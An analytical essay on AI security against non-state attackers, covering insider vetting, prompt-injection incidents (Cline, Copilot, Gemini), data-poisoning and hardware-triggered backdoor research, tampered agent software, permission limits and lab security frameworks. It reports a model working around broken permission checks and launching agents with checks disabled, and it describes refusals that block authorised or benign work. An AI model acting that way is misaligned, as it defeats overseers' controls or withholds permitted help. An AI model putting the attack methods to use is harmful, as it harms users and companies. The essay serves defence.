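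Companies also give this access to contractors and temporary staff, whom they know less well. The group that used Mythos Preview without permission included a contractor's employee, and Tian was an intern. Fast hiring has a similar effect. If a company doubles its staff in a year and nobody leaves, half of its people have been there for less than a year. The kinds of warning signs Bunn and Sagan describe are harder to recognise in a new colleague. Some are also common in the AI industry. For example, many engineers talk to start-ups, but only a few of those who do are stealing documents.

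### The costs of vetting and secrecy

Strict controls on staff could do considerable harm to an AI company. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams, which is harder when teams can't share their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of protecting know-how. Their two lowest security levels mostly extend what companies already do, but the top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might take years to prepare and need a government's help. A researcher with several job offers may prefer an employer without these requirements.

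Vetting also produces false alarms. Suppose that 5 of a company's 5,000 employees would misuse their access. A screening process that flags 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others would identify:

5 × 80 percent = 4 dishonest employees

4,995 × 5 percent ≈ 250 honest employees

More than 98 percent of the people under suspicion would be innocent. Screening by nationality instead, because both Ding and Alfozan are foreign nationals, would put many of a company's best researchers under suspicion and still miss any dishonest Americans. Martin and Mercer add that many established practices in personnel security have only limited evidence behind them, so the drawbacks of strict vetting are easier to see than the benefits.

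The most serious concern is that secrecy can silence people who want to warn the public. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the requirement after the report. An employee may have to reveal confidential information to disclose a safety problem, and a company that wants to hide the problem can call that employee an insider threat.

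Companies can avoid much of this harm by concentrating controls on weights and unsafeguarded models rather than on research in general. Terrorists and criminals have little use for most training methods, so the strictest limits on sharing ideas among staff mainly protect a company against rivals and states. RAND's third security level for weights lets staff use a model but makes it hard to copy, which should interfere with most research much less than a ban on sharing ideas would. Vetting only the people who can copy the weights also reduces false alarms. If a process wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent employees, vetting 50 people would put two or three of them under suspicion, while vetting a staff of 5,000 would put 250 under suspicion.

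Whistleblowers can also have protection without access to everything. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn about risks, while accepting that companies could still protect their trade secrets. They asked for an anonymous way to take concerns to a company's board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. An employee could report a failed safety test this way without a copy of the model's weights. A California law in force since January 2026 gives special protection to employees of leading developers who report catastrophic risks, but only if their jobs include assessing or managing such risks. Other employees would have to rely on general whistleblower law.

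## Turning a deployed AI system against its owner

Companies now give AI agents access similar to that of employees, who can use it to do a lot of harm. A coding agent may read private source code and run commands on a programmer's computer, and an office agent may read the company's mail and send replies. Anyone who can make such an agent follow their instructions can use its access without bribing an employee or breaking into an account.

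An attacker who takes control of a deployed AI agent gains its permissions, however capable the model is. A thief would gain more from a mediocre model that can transfer money than from a much more capable one that can only chat.

Attackers can reach an agent through the material it reads, the data its developer trains it on, or the software and files it runs on.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

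In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something an agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a code comment. This can work because a language model receives its user's instructions and the outside material as one stream of text. Developers train models to treat the outside material only as information, but the training is not fully reliable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 points out that the attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

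An attack on the AI coding assistant Cline in February 2026 shows how a hidden instruction can turn an AI agent against its owner. Cline's developers used an AI agent to sort the problem reports that anyone could post on the project's public page. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could take over this agent by putting an instruction in a report's title and, after several more steps, obtain the keys for publishing new versions of Cline. Eight days after he disclosed this, somebody used a stolen key to publish an altered version, which people downloaded about 4,000 times in eight hours. It installed another AI agent that was not malicious in itself, so the harm was slight, but a version that stole passwords could have spread just as fast. The hidden instruction would have achieved very little if the sorting agent had only been able to label reports, but it also had permission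 to run commands.

The newest detailed success rates for attacks on a leading agent come from Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Anthropic released the model's successor on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). One test used 1,804 attacks that the security company Gray Swan had collected in public competitions and that had worked against several models. The attacks covered 37 scenarios and were designed to make agents leak private data, destroy files, damage systems or send payments.

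| Model | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best result from another company | 9.2% |
| Most other companies' models | 24% to 53% |

A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time. Attempts by email cost almost nothing, so even this rate could matter. If an attacker reached 100,000 such agents, the average result would be:

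100,000 × 0.1 percent = 100 subverted agents

A particular email would probably work on far more agents than that or on none, because the rate is an average over many different attacks.

These rates also go out of date quickly. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported that attackers succeeded against it within 15 attempts 2.0 percent of the time. By September the figure was 4.8 percent, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results. Anthropic also changed how it ran the test, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

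Testing a model against a fixed list of attacks makes it look safer than it is, because real attackers change whatever fails. Gray Swan therefore also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models, and let it make 200 attempts per scenario against newer models. Against Fable 5.1, the attacker succeeded in 9.26 percent of its attempts, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic then added probes, which inspect incoming material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it. The attacker's success rate fell to 2.05 percent, but it still succeeded at least once in 18 scenarios. Against Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, it succeeded in only 0.3 percent of attempts and at least once in 7 scenarios, even without the probes, so a more capable model is not necessarily harder to subvert.

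Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive. Real attackers usually cannot practise on the exact task they want to disrupt, and each failed attempt increases the risk of detection. The results are therefore better evidence that a determined attacker can find a way in than evidence of how often attackers do.

The risk also depends on the environment an agent works in. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed every time in one restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on the first attempt and 78.6 percent of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1 percent. Opus 5, tested as a browser agent, withstood the attacks in all 129 scenarios.

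Progress has been uneven, though. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers in Norway, criticised Anthropic for reporting a decline in Mythos 5's resistance to prompt injection under a reassuring headline. OpenAI has conceded that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

### Harmful examples in training data

Data poisoning takes place earlier, while a developer is training the model. The attacker adds harmful examples to the training data to create a backdoor, which makes the finished model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger. Developers collect much of their data from the public web, where anyone can post a page.

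Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data, which trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

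A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, a tiny part of the largest models' data:

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016 percent

Souly and colleagues also trained existing models further so that a trigger would make them comply with harmful requests. They again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

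This result suggests that poisoning a leading model takes fewer resources than people had thought, but it may not be much easier. Anthropic noted that it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing code with hidden flaws. An attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen pages into the training data, and anyone who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer. The backdoor also has to survive the developer's later training, and in one of the experiments further training on clean data gradually weakened it.

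The number 250 also does not apply to every attack. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes one whose success depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. In that attack, 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000.

Adding clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the original model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, without the German instruction, the trained model answered in German 72 percent of the time if a question mentioned Michael. It still answered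 everyone else in English.

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple explanation. Every poisoned list combines the same task, continuing a series of numbers, with the same trigger, the name Michael. Training on these lists alone gives the model no way to tell which of the two goes with German, and it tends to settle on the task. The clean lists have the task without the trigger, which resolves the question:

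poisoned lists: task + trigger → German

clean lists: task alone → no German

both together: the trigger accounts for the German

The same thing happened with a more worrying trait. The researchers trained a model on examples of cheating at small tasks, each with an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. When all the examples showed cheating, 6.7 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that instruction were harmful or otherwise misaligned, about the same as before training. When four-fifths of the examples were free of cheating, that rate rose to 15.7 percent, but the rate under an ordinary instruction did not change.

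The models were small, and the effect needed a minimum number of poisoned examples as well as clean data that closely resembled them. Still, the finding means that a company could test a suspicious batch of data by training a model on that batch alone, see nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing the batch with its own clean data. It would have to test the full mixture, and even then the testers might not think to try the trigger.

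No terrorist or criminal group is publicly known to have planted a harmful backdoor in a leading model this way. A company that adapts a model to its own business may be an easier target than a leading developer because it trains the model on far fewer examples. If it buys those examples from a contractor, an attacker needs only to get a job at the contractor to tamper with them.

### Tampered software and model files

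An agent depends on ordinary software as well as its model, and an attacker can alter either. In July 2025 an attacker proposed a change to the public code of an extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, and Amazon included it in an official release. The change added an instruction for the assistant to delete users' files and their data in the cloud. Users had installed the extension more than 900,000 times. Amazon said that an error kept the added code from running and that no customers lost anything. It traced the problem to an access key whose permissions were too broad. The attacker told the news site 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's poor security.

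A month later, the attack on Nx, a free tool that programmers download millions of times a week, did real damage. Attackers stole a publishing key and released altered versions of the tool, which stayed available for about five hours. These collected passwords and keys from programmers' computers and posted them on public pages in the victims' accounts. The security company GitGuardian counted 2,349 different secrets. The attackers then used some of them to make thousands of private code collections public.

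If a victim had a coding agent from Anthropic, Google or Amazon, the malicious program told it to search for valuable files and turned off its usual requests for approval. Some of the agents refused. The agents probably added little to the damage, because ordinary malware can search a disk too. But the attackers used capable AI models without stealing or paying for them, on machines where the owners had already given the agents access.

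Model files can also hide a backdoor. In November 2026 the security company CertiK demonstrated a method called Weight2Shell, using a modified open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) reports that the researchers ran the same file on two machines and typed the same greeting. The model replied politely on a cloud server, but on a MacBook it made a coding agent open the calculator, a harmless stand-in for a damaging command.

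The Mac rounds some extremely small numbers down to zero while the server keeps them, and CertiK had trained the model so that this difference changed its answer. Checking that a file matches the published version would not reveal the backdoor if the published version already contained it. A company could also test the file thoroughly on a server and still miss behaviour that appears only on employees' laptops, so it should test a model on every kind of machine that will run it.

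Weight2Shell was a laboratory demonstration, and an attacker would still have to persuade someone to install the altered model. The Hacker News notes that the consequences can be serious if the agent has permission to run the command the model generates. Without that permission, the backdoor could only produce misleading text.

### How harm grows with the system's role

A subverted coding assistant first exposes one programmer's files and keys. The harm can spread if those keys let the attacker publish software that others use, as happened with Cline and Nx. A programmer who maintains a popular tool is therefore a much more valuable target than one who works on a private website.

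An attack on a company-wide agent can expose more data because the agent can search many people's mail and documents. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, disclose internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. Two months later, attackers stole the access keys of Drift, a chatbot that sales teams connect to their customer records. The keys let them copy data from more than 700 organisations without having to deceive the model.

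Outside laboratories, attackers are known to have gained mainly data and login details from subverted AI systems. These give criminals good reason to attack an agent. The thefts support the claim that seizing AI is a greater danger than building it, but they are much weaker evidence about mass violence. Nobody has publicly documented a case in which a non-state group subverted an AI system and caused a blackout, took control of a weapon or killed anyone.

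An attacker could cause physical harm by hijacking an AI system that controls machinery. In 2025 Israeli researchers hid instructions in calendar invitations and got Google's Gemini assistant to switch off lights, open shutters and turn on a boiler in a flat. Google has since added defences. Similar access did damage on a larger scale in 2000, without AI, when Vitek Boden, a former contractor in the Australian district of Maroochy, sent false radio commands to its sewage system and released about 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks and rivers. The pumps accepted commands from anyone able to send them, and an AI agent in charge of such pumps would give an attacker a similar opportunity.

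The harm an attacker can cause depends partly on the safeguards between the AI agent's commands and the machine. A mechanical valve that limits pressure will work even if the agent orders something dangerous. Similarly, an attacker who subverts a weapons system that recommends targets still needs an officer to accept a false recommendation, unless the system can fire without approval. An officer who accepts nearly every recommendation provides little protection.

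Whether the company can undo the damage also matters. It can restore deleted files from a backup and sometimes recover a payment, but it cannot make stolen records secret again. An agent that can only read sensitive documents may therefore be more dangerous than one that can only delete them, if the company has good backups.

### Why permissions matter more than a perfect model

Since no developer has made a model that attackers can never subvert, a company should decide how much harm an agent could do if an attack succeeded. Suppose an agent can pay out $100,000 a day and an attacker has a 1 percent chance of taking it over. The expected loss is:

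1 percent × $100,000 = $1,000

A model ten times harder to subvert would reduce this to $100. Keeping the original model but limiting it to $1,000 a day without a person's approval would reduce it to:

1 percent × $1,000 = $10

The limit also protects the company better if the 1 percent estimate is wrong. Even if every attack succeeded, the company would lose at most $1,000 a day, as long as the attacker could not change the limit or get a false payment approved.

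Leaks of information are harder to limit this way, because a single message can contain a company's most valuable secret. The programmer Simon Willison has pointed out that agents are most dangerous when they can read private data, receive material from strangers and send information out. Removing any one of these three conditions prevents most data theft by prompt injection. For example, an agent that reads strangers' emails could draft replies for a person to send, and an agent that searches confidential files could work without access to the web.

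These limits make an assistant less useful, since one that cannot send an email saves its user less time. One of the few direct measurements of this loss comes from CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. In CaMeL, one model plans the work using only the user's request. A second model reads outside material but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks actions that break the rules. In a standard test, the protected agent completed 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected one. That is a modest loss for much stronger protection, but somebody has to write the rules, and the loss could be larger in an office where the work changes every day.

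Filters against misuse also have drawbacks. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post on Fable 5.1, reports that safeguards against hacking lowered the model's score on a test of command-line work by 5.1 points, although the tasks involved no hacking. This shows that blocking dangerous actions can easily block useful ones too, though the test did not measure permission limits.

Some developers give up more usefulness to restrict the riskiest actions. 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), a Chinese article on leaked instructions for Fable 5.2, reports that the model's agent cannot use the usual file-deletion command by default, and that it refuses to trade shares, transfer money or type in real passwords even if the user has authorised it. This is inconvenient for a user who wants help paying a bill and has to do the last step alone, but it also means an attacker gains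 nothing by forging the user's approval.

Limits work best when software outside the model enforces them. A rule that exists only in the model's instructions depends on the model following it, which a prompt injection is designed to prevent. The unauthorised change to Grok's instructions bypassed a review that was apparently only a rule for staff. Claude Code uses separate software to check the agent's actions and block potentially dangerous ones, and also inspects incoming material for hidden instructions, so an attacker has to get past both.

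Even then, the software that enforces permissions has to work. During internal use, Anthropic found cases in which Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, worked around broken permission checks or started other agents with the checks switched off. The model did this to finish its users' tasks, and these cases made up less than 0.01 percent of monitored activity, but an attacker could use the same gaps.

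Asking a person to approve every action is a poor substitute for firm limits. Someone who sees a hundred requests a day will soon approve them without reading, much as the officer at Y-12 silenced an alarm without looking outside. A company can avoid this by letting the agent take harmless actions on its own and requiring approval only for those that are expensive or hard to undo.

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. The leaders ranked better systems for managing agents' permissions third, behind a national policy to deter theft and sabotage by states and better sharing of information about attacks. One of the report's authors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, but the ranking came from the leaders, and RAND had independent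 reviewers check the work for bias.

Limiting an agent's permissions helps least when its job requires dangerous ones. An agent that balances a power grid has to be able to disconnect customers, sometimes faster than anyone could approve. Its owner can limit how many customers it disconnects at once and keep strangers' messages from reaching it, but still needs a model that is hard to subvert. If neither the limits nor the model is good enough, the owner can leave the job to older software that does not take instructions in ordinary language.

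## Where security spending reduces the most risk

A non-state actor can get dangerous AI by six routes, and no company or government can afford the best possible defence against all of them. The table applies the five questions to each route.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Insider help | Capability gained | How long it lasts | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Hundreds of millions of dollars, thousands of chips, experienced engineers | Useful for know-how | A leading model without safeguards | For good, though rivals soon overtake it | The cost, and cloud companies that notice the customer |
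| Distilling | Thousands of dollars or more, and some skill | Unnecessary | Some of a stronger model's skills | For good | Watching for repetitive questions, if the campaign is large |
| Downloading | Nothing for the file, about $1,150 a day to run a large model privately | Unnecessary | A model usually two to seven months behind the best | For good | Only decisions made before release |
| Stealing | Up to $1 million and months of work, or a job with the right access | Very useful | The newest model without safeguards | For good, with a lead of some months | Few copies, few people with access, approval by two people |
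| Hijacking | A working key or a vendor's login | Often useful | Answers from a guarded model | Hours to weeks | Tight control of vendors and keys, fast detection |
| Subverting | An email, a tampered file or a publishing key | Useful but unnecessary | Whatever the system has permission to do | Until the owner notices | Limits on permissions |

The owner of a system can end a hijacking or a subversion, so spending on quick detection is worthwhile. Nobody can take back a stolen or downloaded model, so almost all spending against theft and downloading has to go into prevention.

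### A simple model of the risk

Kempkey and colleagues multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the severity. Adding up that product for every route gives a yearly total:

yearly risk = sum over all routes of (attempts × chance of success × harm)

The numbers below are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. One unit of harm is the average damage from one successful hijacking. A theft counts as ten units because the stolen model has no filters and nobody can switch it off.

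| Route | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | 20 | 10% | 1 | 2.00 |
| Theft | 2 | 2% | 10 | 0.40 |
| Building | 1 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.01 |
| Total | | | | 2.41 |

Suppose a company can afford one of two measures. Stricter control of accounts would deter half of the hijackers:

10 fewer attempts × 10% × 1 = 1.0 saved

Better protection of the weights would halve a thief's chance of success, from 2 to 1 percent:

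2 attempts × 1% × 10 = 0.2 saved

Spending on account controls reduces risk five times as much as the same spending on preventing theft, even when a theft does ten times the harm of a hijacking. Preventing theft becomes the better purchase if a theft does more than 50 times the harm, which is possible for an AI model that can help with biological weapons. This comparison leaves out subversion because the harm from subversion depends on the system's permissions, not on the AI model's abilities.

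### Attackers who switch routes

The calculation assumes that deterred hijackers give up. If one of them tries to steal the weights instead, and has the same odds as other thieves, the added risk is:

1 attempt × 2% × 10 = 0.2

That is twice the 0.1 the same person contributed as a hijacker. If five of the ten switch, the total is back to 2.41 and the company has gained nothing. If six switch, the total is 2.61, and if all ten do, it is 3.41. Buying both measures prevents this increase, because with a thief's chance at 1 percent, the total is 2.21 even if all ten switch.

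Real displacement from hijacking to theft is probably much smaller. Someone who buys stolen keys for a few dollars seldom has the skill or money to rob a data centre, and would more likely open an account under a false name. In 2009 the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures against ordinary crime. They found displacement in about a quarter of their observations, and found that crime also fell nearby about as often. Terrorists may adapt more. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in 1993 that airport metal detectors had reduced aircraft hijackings but that other kinds of hostage-taking had increased. Neither study concerns AI, and there is no good evidence yet on how often people trying to seize AI switch from one route to another.

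An easier alternative attracts more of them, and downloading is the easiest. Suppose an open-weight model crosses the danger threshold, meaning that it can give serious help with an attack, and 100 people who intend harm download it in a year. A download always succeeds:

100 downloads × 100% × 1 = 100

The total risk is now 102.41. Deterring half the hijackers still reduces it by 1.0, but that is only about 1 percent of the total, and halving the success rate of theft reduces it by 0.2 percent. If only one downloader in ten does any harm, the total is 12.41, and the same two measures reduce it by 8 percent and 1.6 percent. With the total at 102.41, preventing just 5 percent of the harm from downloads would cut the risk by more than twice as much as ending hijacking, theft and building altogether.

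This result depends on whether the open model is capable enough to give serious help. A model below that threshold adds nothing to the total, however many people download it. By the time an open model catches up, defenders may have repaired the flaws it could find, which would lower the harm per download.

### What the main measures cost and prevent

AI companies publish very little about what security costs them, so the ratings in this table are rough.

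| Measure | Routes it closes | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies of the weights | Theft | Low, with some inconvenience | Good: the known leaks came from copies outside the developer's own storage |
| Upload limits | Theft over a network | Low on servers that send only text, high in research | Calculations and divided expert opinion |
| Two-person approval | Theft and tampering by insiders | Low, mostly delay | Good at nuclear sites, indirect for AI |
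| Control of vendors' access | Hijacking | Low | Strong: vendors were the way in to restricted models |
| Customer checks and monitoring | Hijacking, misuse of paid accounts, large distillation campaigns | Moderate, with a loss of privacy | Mixed: they catch many attackers, often after the harm |
| Hardware protection | Theft, including by states | High | Little experience at full scale |
| Limits on agents' permissions | Subversion | Low to moderate, with less useful agents | Good: laboratory tests and known attacks |
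| Testing before open release | Downloading | Low for the tests, high if the developer withholds the model | Mixed: safeguards come off, removed knowledge lasts longer |

Gekker and colleagues produced the only systematic ranking of such measures. They had 14 workshop participants score possible priorities by importance, and asked seven other experts how hard each would be to carry out. They then calculated each measure's cost-effectiveness from its importance, the effort it takes and how much others are already working on it. "Cost" here includes organisational difficulty as well as money.

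Using special hardware to protect the weights while they are in use ranked fourth for importance, and storing them in a tamper-proof module ranked eighth. Neither was among the ten most cost-effective priorities, which began with a shared collection of security tools and guidance, standards for simulated attacks, and plans for responding to incidents. Only sharing information about attacks and managing the risks of agents made both lists. The ranking deserves some caution because it puts standards for simulated attacks second for cost-effectiveness, and three of its authors disclosed that they work for Irregular, a company that sells simulated attacks.

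The workshop's list is also weighted towards measures that one organisation can take on behalf of everybody. The known incidents are a better guide to what a single company should buy first.

#### Guarding the weights cheaply

Several of the cheapest measures work together. In 2024 Anthropic described plans to replace permanent access to its model weights with temporary access. To get it, an employee would have to give a reason, confirm the request with a hardware key and get a colleague's approval. Researchers would get tools to do most of their work without direct access to the weights. The company also planned to leave fake model files on its network, since only an intruder would have a reason to open one.

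These measures require some waiting and engineering work. They guard against both an outsider who has taken over an employee's account and an employee acting alone.

RAND's experts disagreed about whether upload limits are workable. Anthropic's May 2025 report on new protections listed them among the measures the company was using to protect weights against non-state attackers, so a company with a large commercial service has found at least some version of them workable. Anthropic keeps the level of its limits secret, so its example does not show how long they would delay a thief.

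#### Controlling what vendors can do

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 provides a clear example of a company neglecting a cheap measure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside workers rate its answers. About 50,000 people had this access, and most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Vendors had vetted them, but often with checks too weak to stop even a novice who wanted a weapon.

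The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which switched off both the filters and the usual records. Without those records, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the workers had typed in the raw conversations. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse.

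The gap probably did no harm, but Anthropic conceded that an attacker could probably have got a job at a vendor and used the models this way, and that similar gaps it does not know about are now more likely. Such an attacker would not have needed hacking skill or a stolen password. Closing the gap took a change to a setting. Having the model weights, which Anthropic guarded with approvals and upload limits, would have given the attacker little more help with a biological weapon than using the models through the gap.

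Some vendors' workers also used a flaw to get a key that gave them roughly two weeks of access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The Next Web reports that Anthropic learned of an incident from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes. The timing matches, so this is probably the same incident. The quick containment shows that a company can stop a hijacking at little cost once it knows about it, but the two weeks of access show that Anthropic had not spent enough on detection.

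#### Checking and watching customers

Monitoring catches some attackers, including the financially motivated criminals, spyware vendors, politically motivated individuals and suspected state-sponsored groups described in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026). The number of attackers it missed is unknown.

Better testing of the filters has become fairly cheap. Anthropic (2026) built an automated system that looks for ways past its biological weapons filters. The system did at least as well as the best entry from outside experts who had competed for rewards, on all 24 combinations of question and filter. It took one or two days, while the experts had taken weeks or months. An attacker could build a similar system, but would have to run it against the company's service, where thousands of failed attempts should attract attention.

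The main drawback is the loss of privacy. Many business customers want an AI company to keep no record of their requests, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) acknowledges that offering this to everyone would make misuse much harder to detect. The company finished an internal review of the problem in March 2026 and then decided not to set another public deadline, though it says it is changing how it keeps data for some future models. A reasonable compromise would be to keep records for the most dangerous abilities and delete the rest, since a law firm that summarises contracts presents little risk.

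#### Limiting agents and testing open models

Limits on permissions help only against subversion, but few measures against it are more cost-effective. A company can cap an agent's payments in an afternoon. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked general systems for managing permissions third for importance, but not among the ten most cost-effective priorities. This is probably because a standard for every kind of agent takes years of coordination, which a company doesn't need in order to limit its own agent.

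Testing before release matters most for open models because the developer can't fix problems found afterward. The developer of a closed model can take a more gradual approach. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* describes two versions of one model with the same weights. Mythos 5 is for vetted defenders, while Fable 5 is for everyone and has extra safeguards against hacking and biological misuse. If a safeguard fails, Anthropic can repair it the same day.

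The test costs little compared with training, but acting on a bad result costs far more because the developer must give up the release or spend months removing dangerous knowledge. A rule that binds all leading open developers would be worth much more than one company's restraint, which achieves little by itself.

### What companies promise to defend against

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most of what AI companies do to manage risk is still voluntary, as Bengio and colleagues note. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is unusually explicit about which attackers it covers.

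In May 2025, Anthropic introduced protections, which it calls ASL-3, meant to keep non-state attackers from stealing the weights of models that might help someone make biological or chemical weapons. The same month, it narrowed the range of insiders it promised to protect against. Earlier versions of the promise had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded any insider whom a state had compromised and any "sophisticated" insider, meaning someone who had, or could request, access to the systems that handle the weights.

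Anthropic's exclusion covers the employees best placed to steal the weights, whereas RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as well as criminal gangs. Two-person approval still applies to these employees, but Anthropic no longer promises that its defences would stop them. Anthropic was honest to drop the promise, since such employees are hard to stop, but a reader who saw only "protection against non-state actors" would not expect the exclusion.

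The policy changed more fundamentally in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. It dropped that approach, arguing that if a careful company paused alone, less careful ones would take the lead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The gap between them grows with the danger:

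| Ability of the model | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams gain no significant help, including through theft |
| Replaces scarce experts in developing new weapons | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security near SL4 |
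| Automates or greatly speeds up AI research | Research into extreme security, and close monitoring of its own AI development | Security near SL4, and controls on every insider, including the chief executive |

The top row matters most for non-state attackers, and Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation there but does not guarantee it. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, says the aim is to be "highly protected against most attackers’ attempts" to steal weights. In October 2026, Anthropic set targets of January 2027 for central records of all critical development work and July 2027 for a broad improvement in security. AI will search the records for suspicious behaviour by employees and other AI systems. These targets are not binding, and the company has already moved some dates.

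Other companies set different security standards. In February 2025, Google DeepMind recommended security at about SL2 for models that could help substantially with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could automate AI research. SL2 is below the level that RAND thought likely to stop a criminal gang or an insider. Google may well have stronger defences than its framework recommends, but outsiders cannot check.

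### Progress towards SL5

Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which is trying to make RAND's highest security level achievable for AI companies. In May 2025 she estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, while a few had begun parts of SL4 and some were far behind. She stressed that this was her own assessment and that companies do not publish their levels (Thiergart 2025, *Security*, conference talk). If she was right, many leading companies had not yet reached SL3, the level meant to stop criminals, let alone the one meant to stop states.

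The Security Level 5 (SL5) Task Force brings together more than 50 people, including decision-makers at AI companies, data centre operators and national security officials, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, though it does not expect them to adopt it at once (SL5 Task Force, 2026). Being able to switch that quickly requires early decisions about buildings, chips and staff, which take years to change.

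*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first standard covering those decisions. It contains 43 controls and aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) addresses a narrower problem, the design of data centres that only run finished models. Its design divides the data centre into separate parts with one-way data links, so an intruder who got in through such a link could not send the weights back out through it.

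Three problems stand in the way:

- The chips are not ready. According to the SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture*, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor to keep their memory isolated, and chip makers do not claim to withstand someone who can physically tamper with the hardware.
- Isolation could restrict training. If companies cannot secure fast connections between data centres, they may have to carry data between sites on physical disks, which the SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* warns could rule out training one model across several places.
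- Monitoring slows the machines. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that methods which work on an office network may not cope with the volume of data in AI training, and that shutting down chips to contain an intruder wastes expensive computing time.

Thiergart adds that dividing up information as strictly as American intelligence agencies do would slow research too much, and that government clearances take too long for an industry with so many foreign staff.

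In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes of them to measure how much they would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not yet given physical security the same attention. It had also built a system to check that answers come from a particular set of weights, which could reveal that someone had swapped or altered a model.

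Little of this is necessary against non-state attackers. SL5 is meant to withstand leading states, and no terrorist group or ransomware gang can operate on that scale. To protect against non-state attackers, a company should reach SL3 first. At a July 2026 workshop, the American standards agency NIST set aside time for an SL3 standard from RAND as well as the SL5 one (NIST, 2026). NIST has also drafted basic security recommendations for AI data centres, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley.

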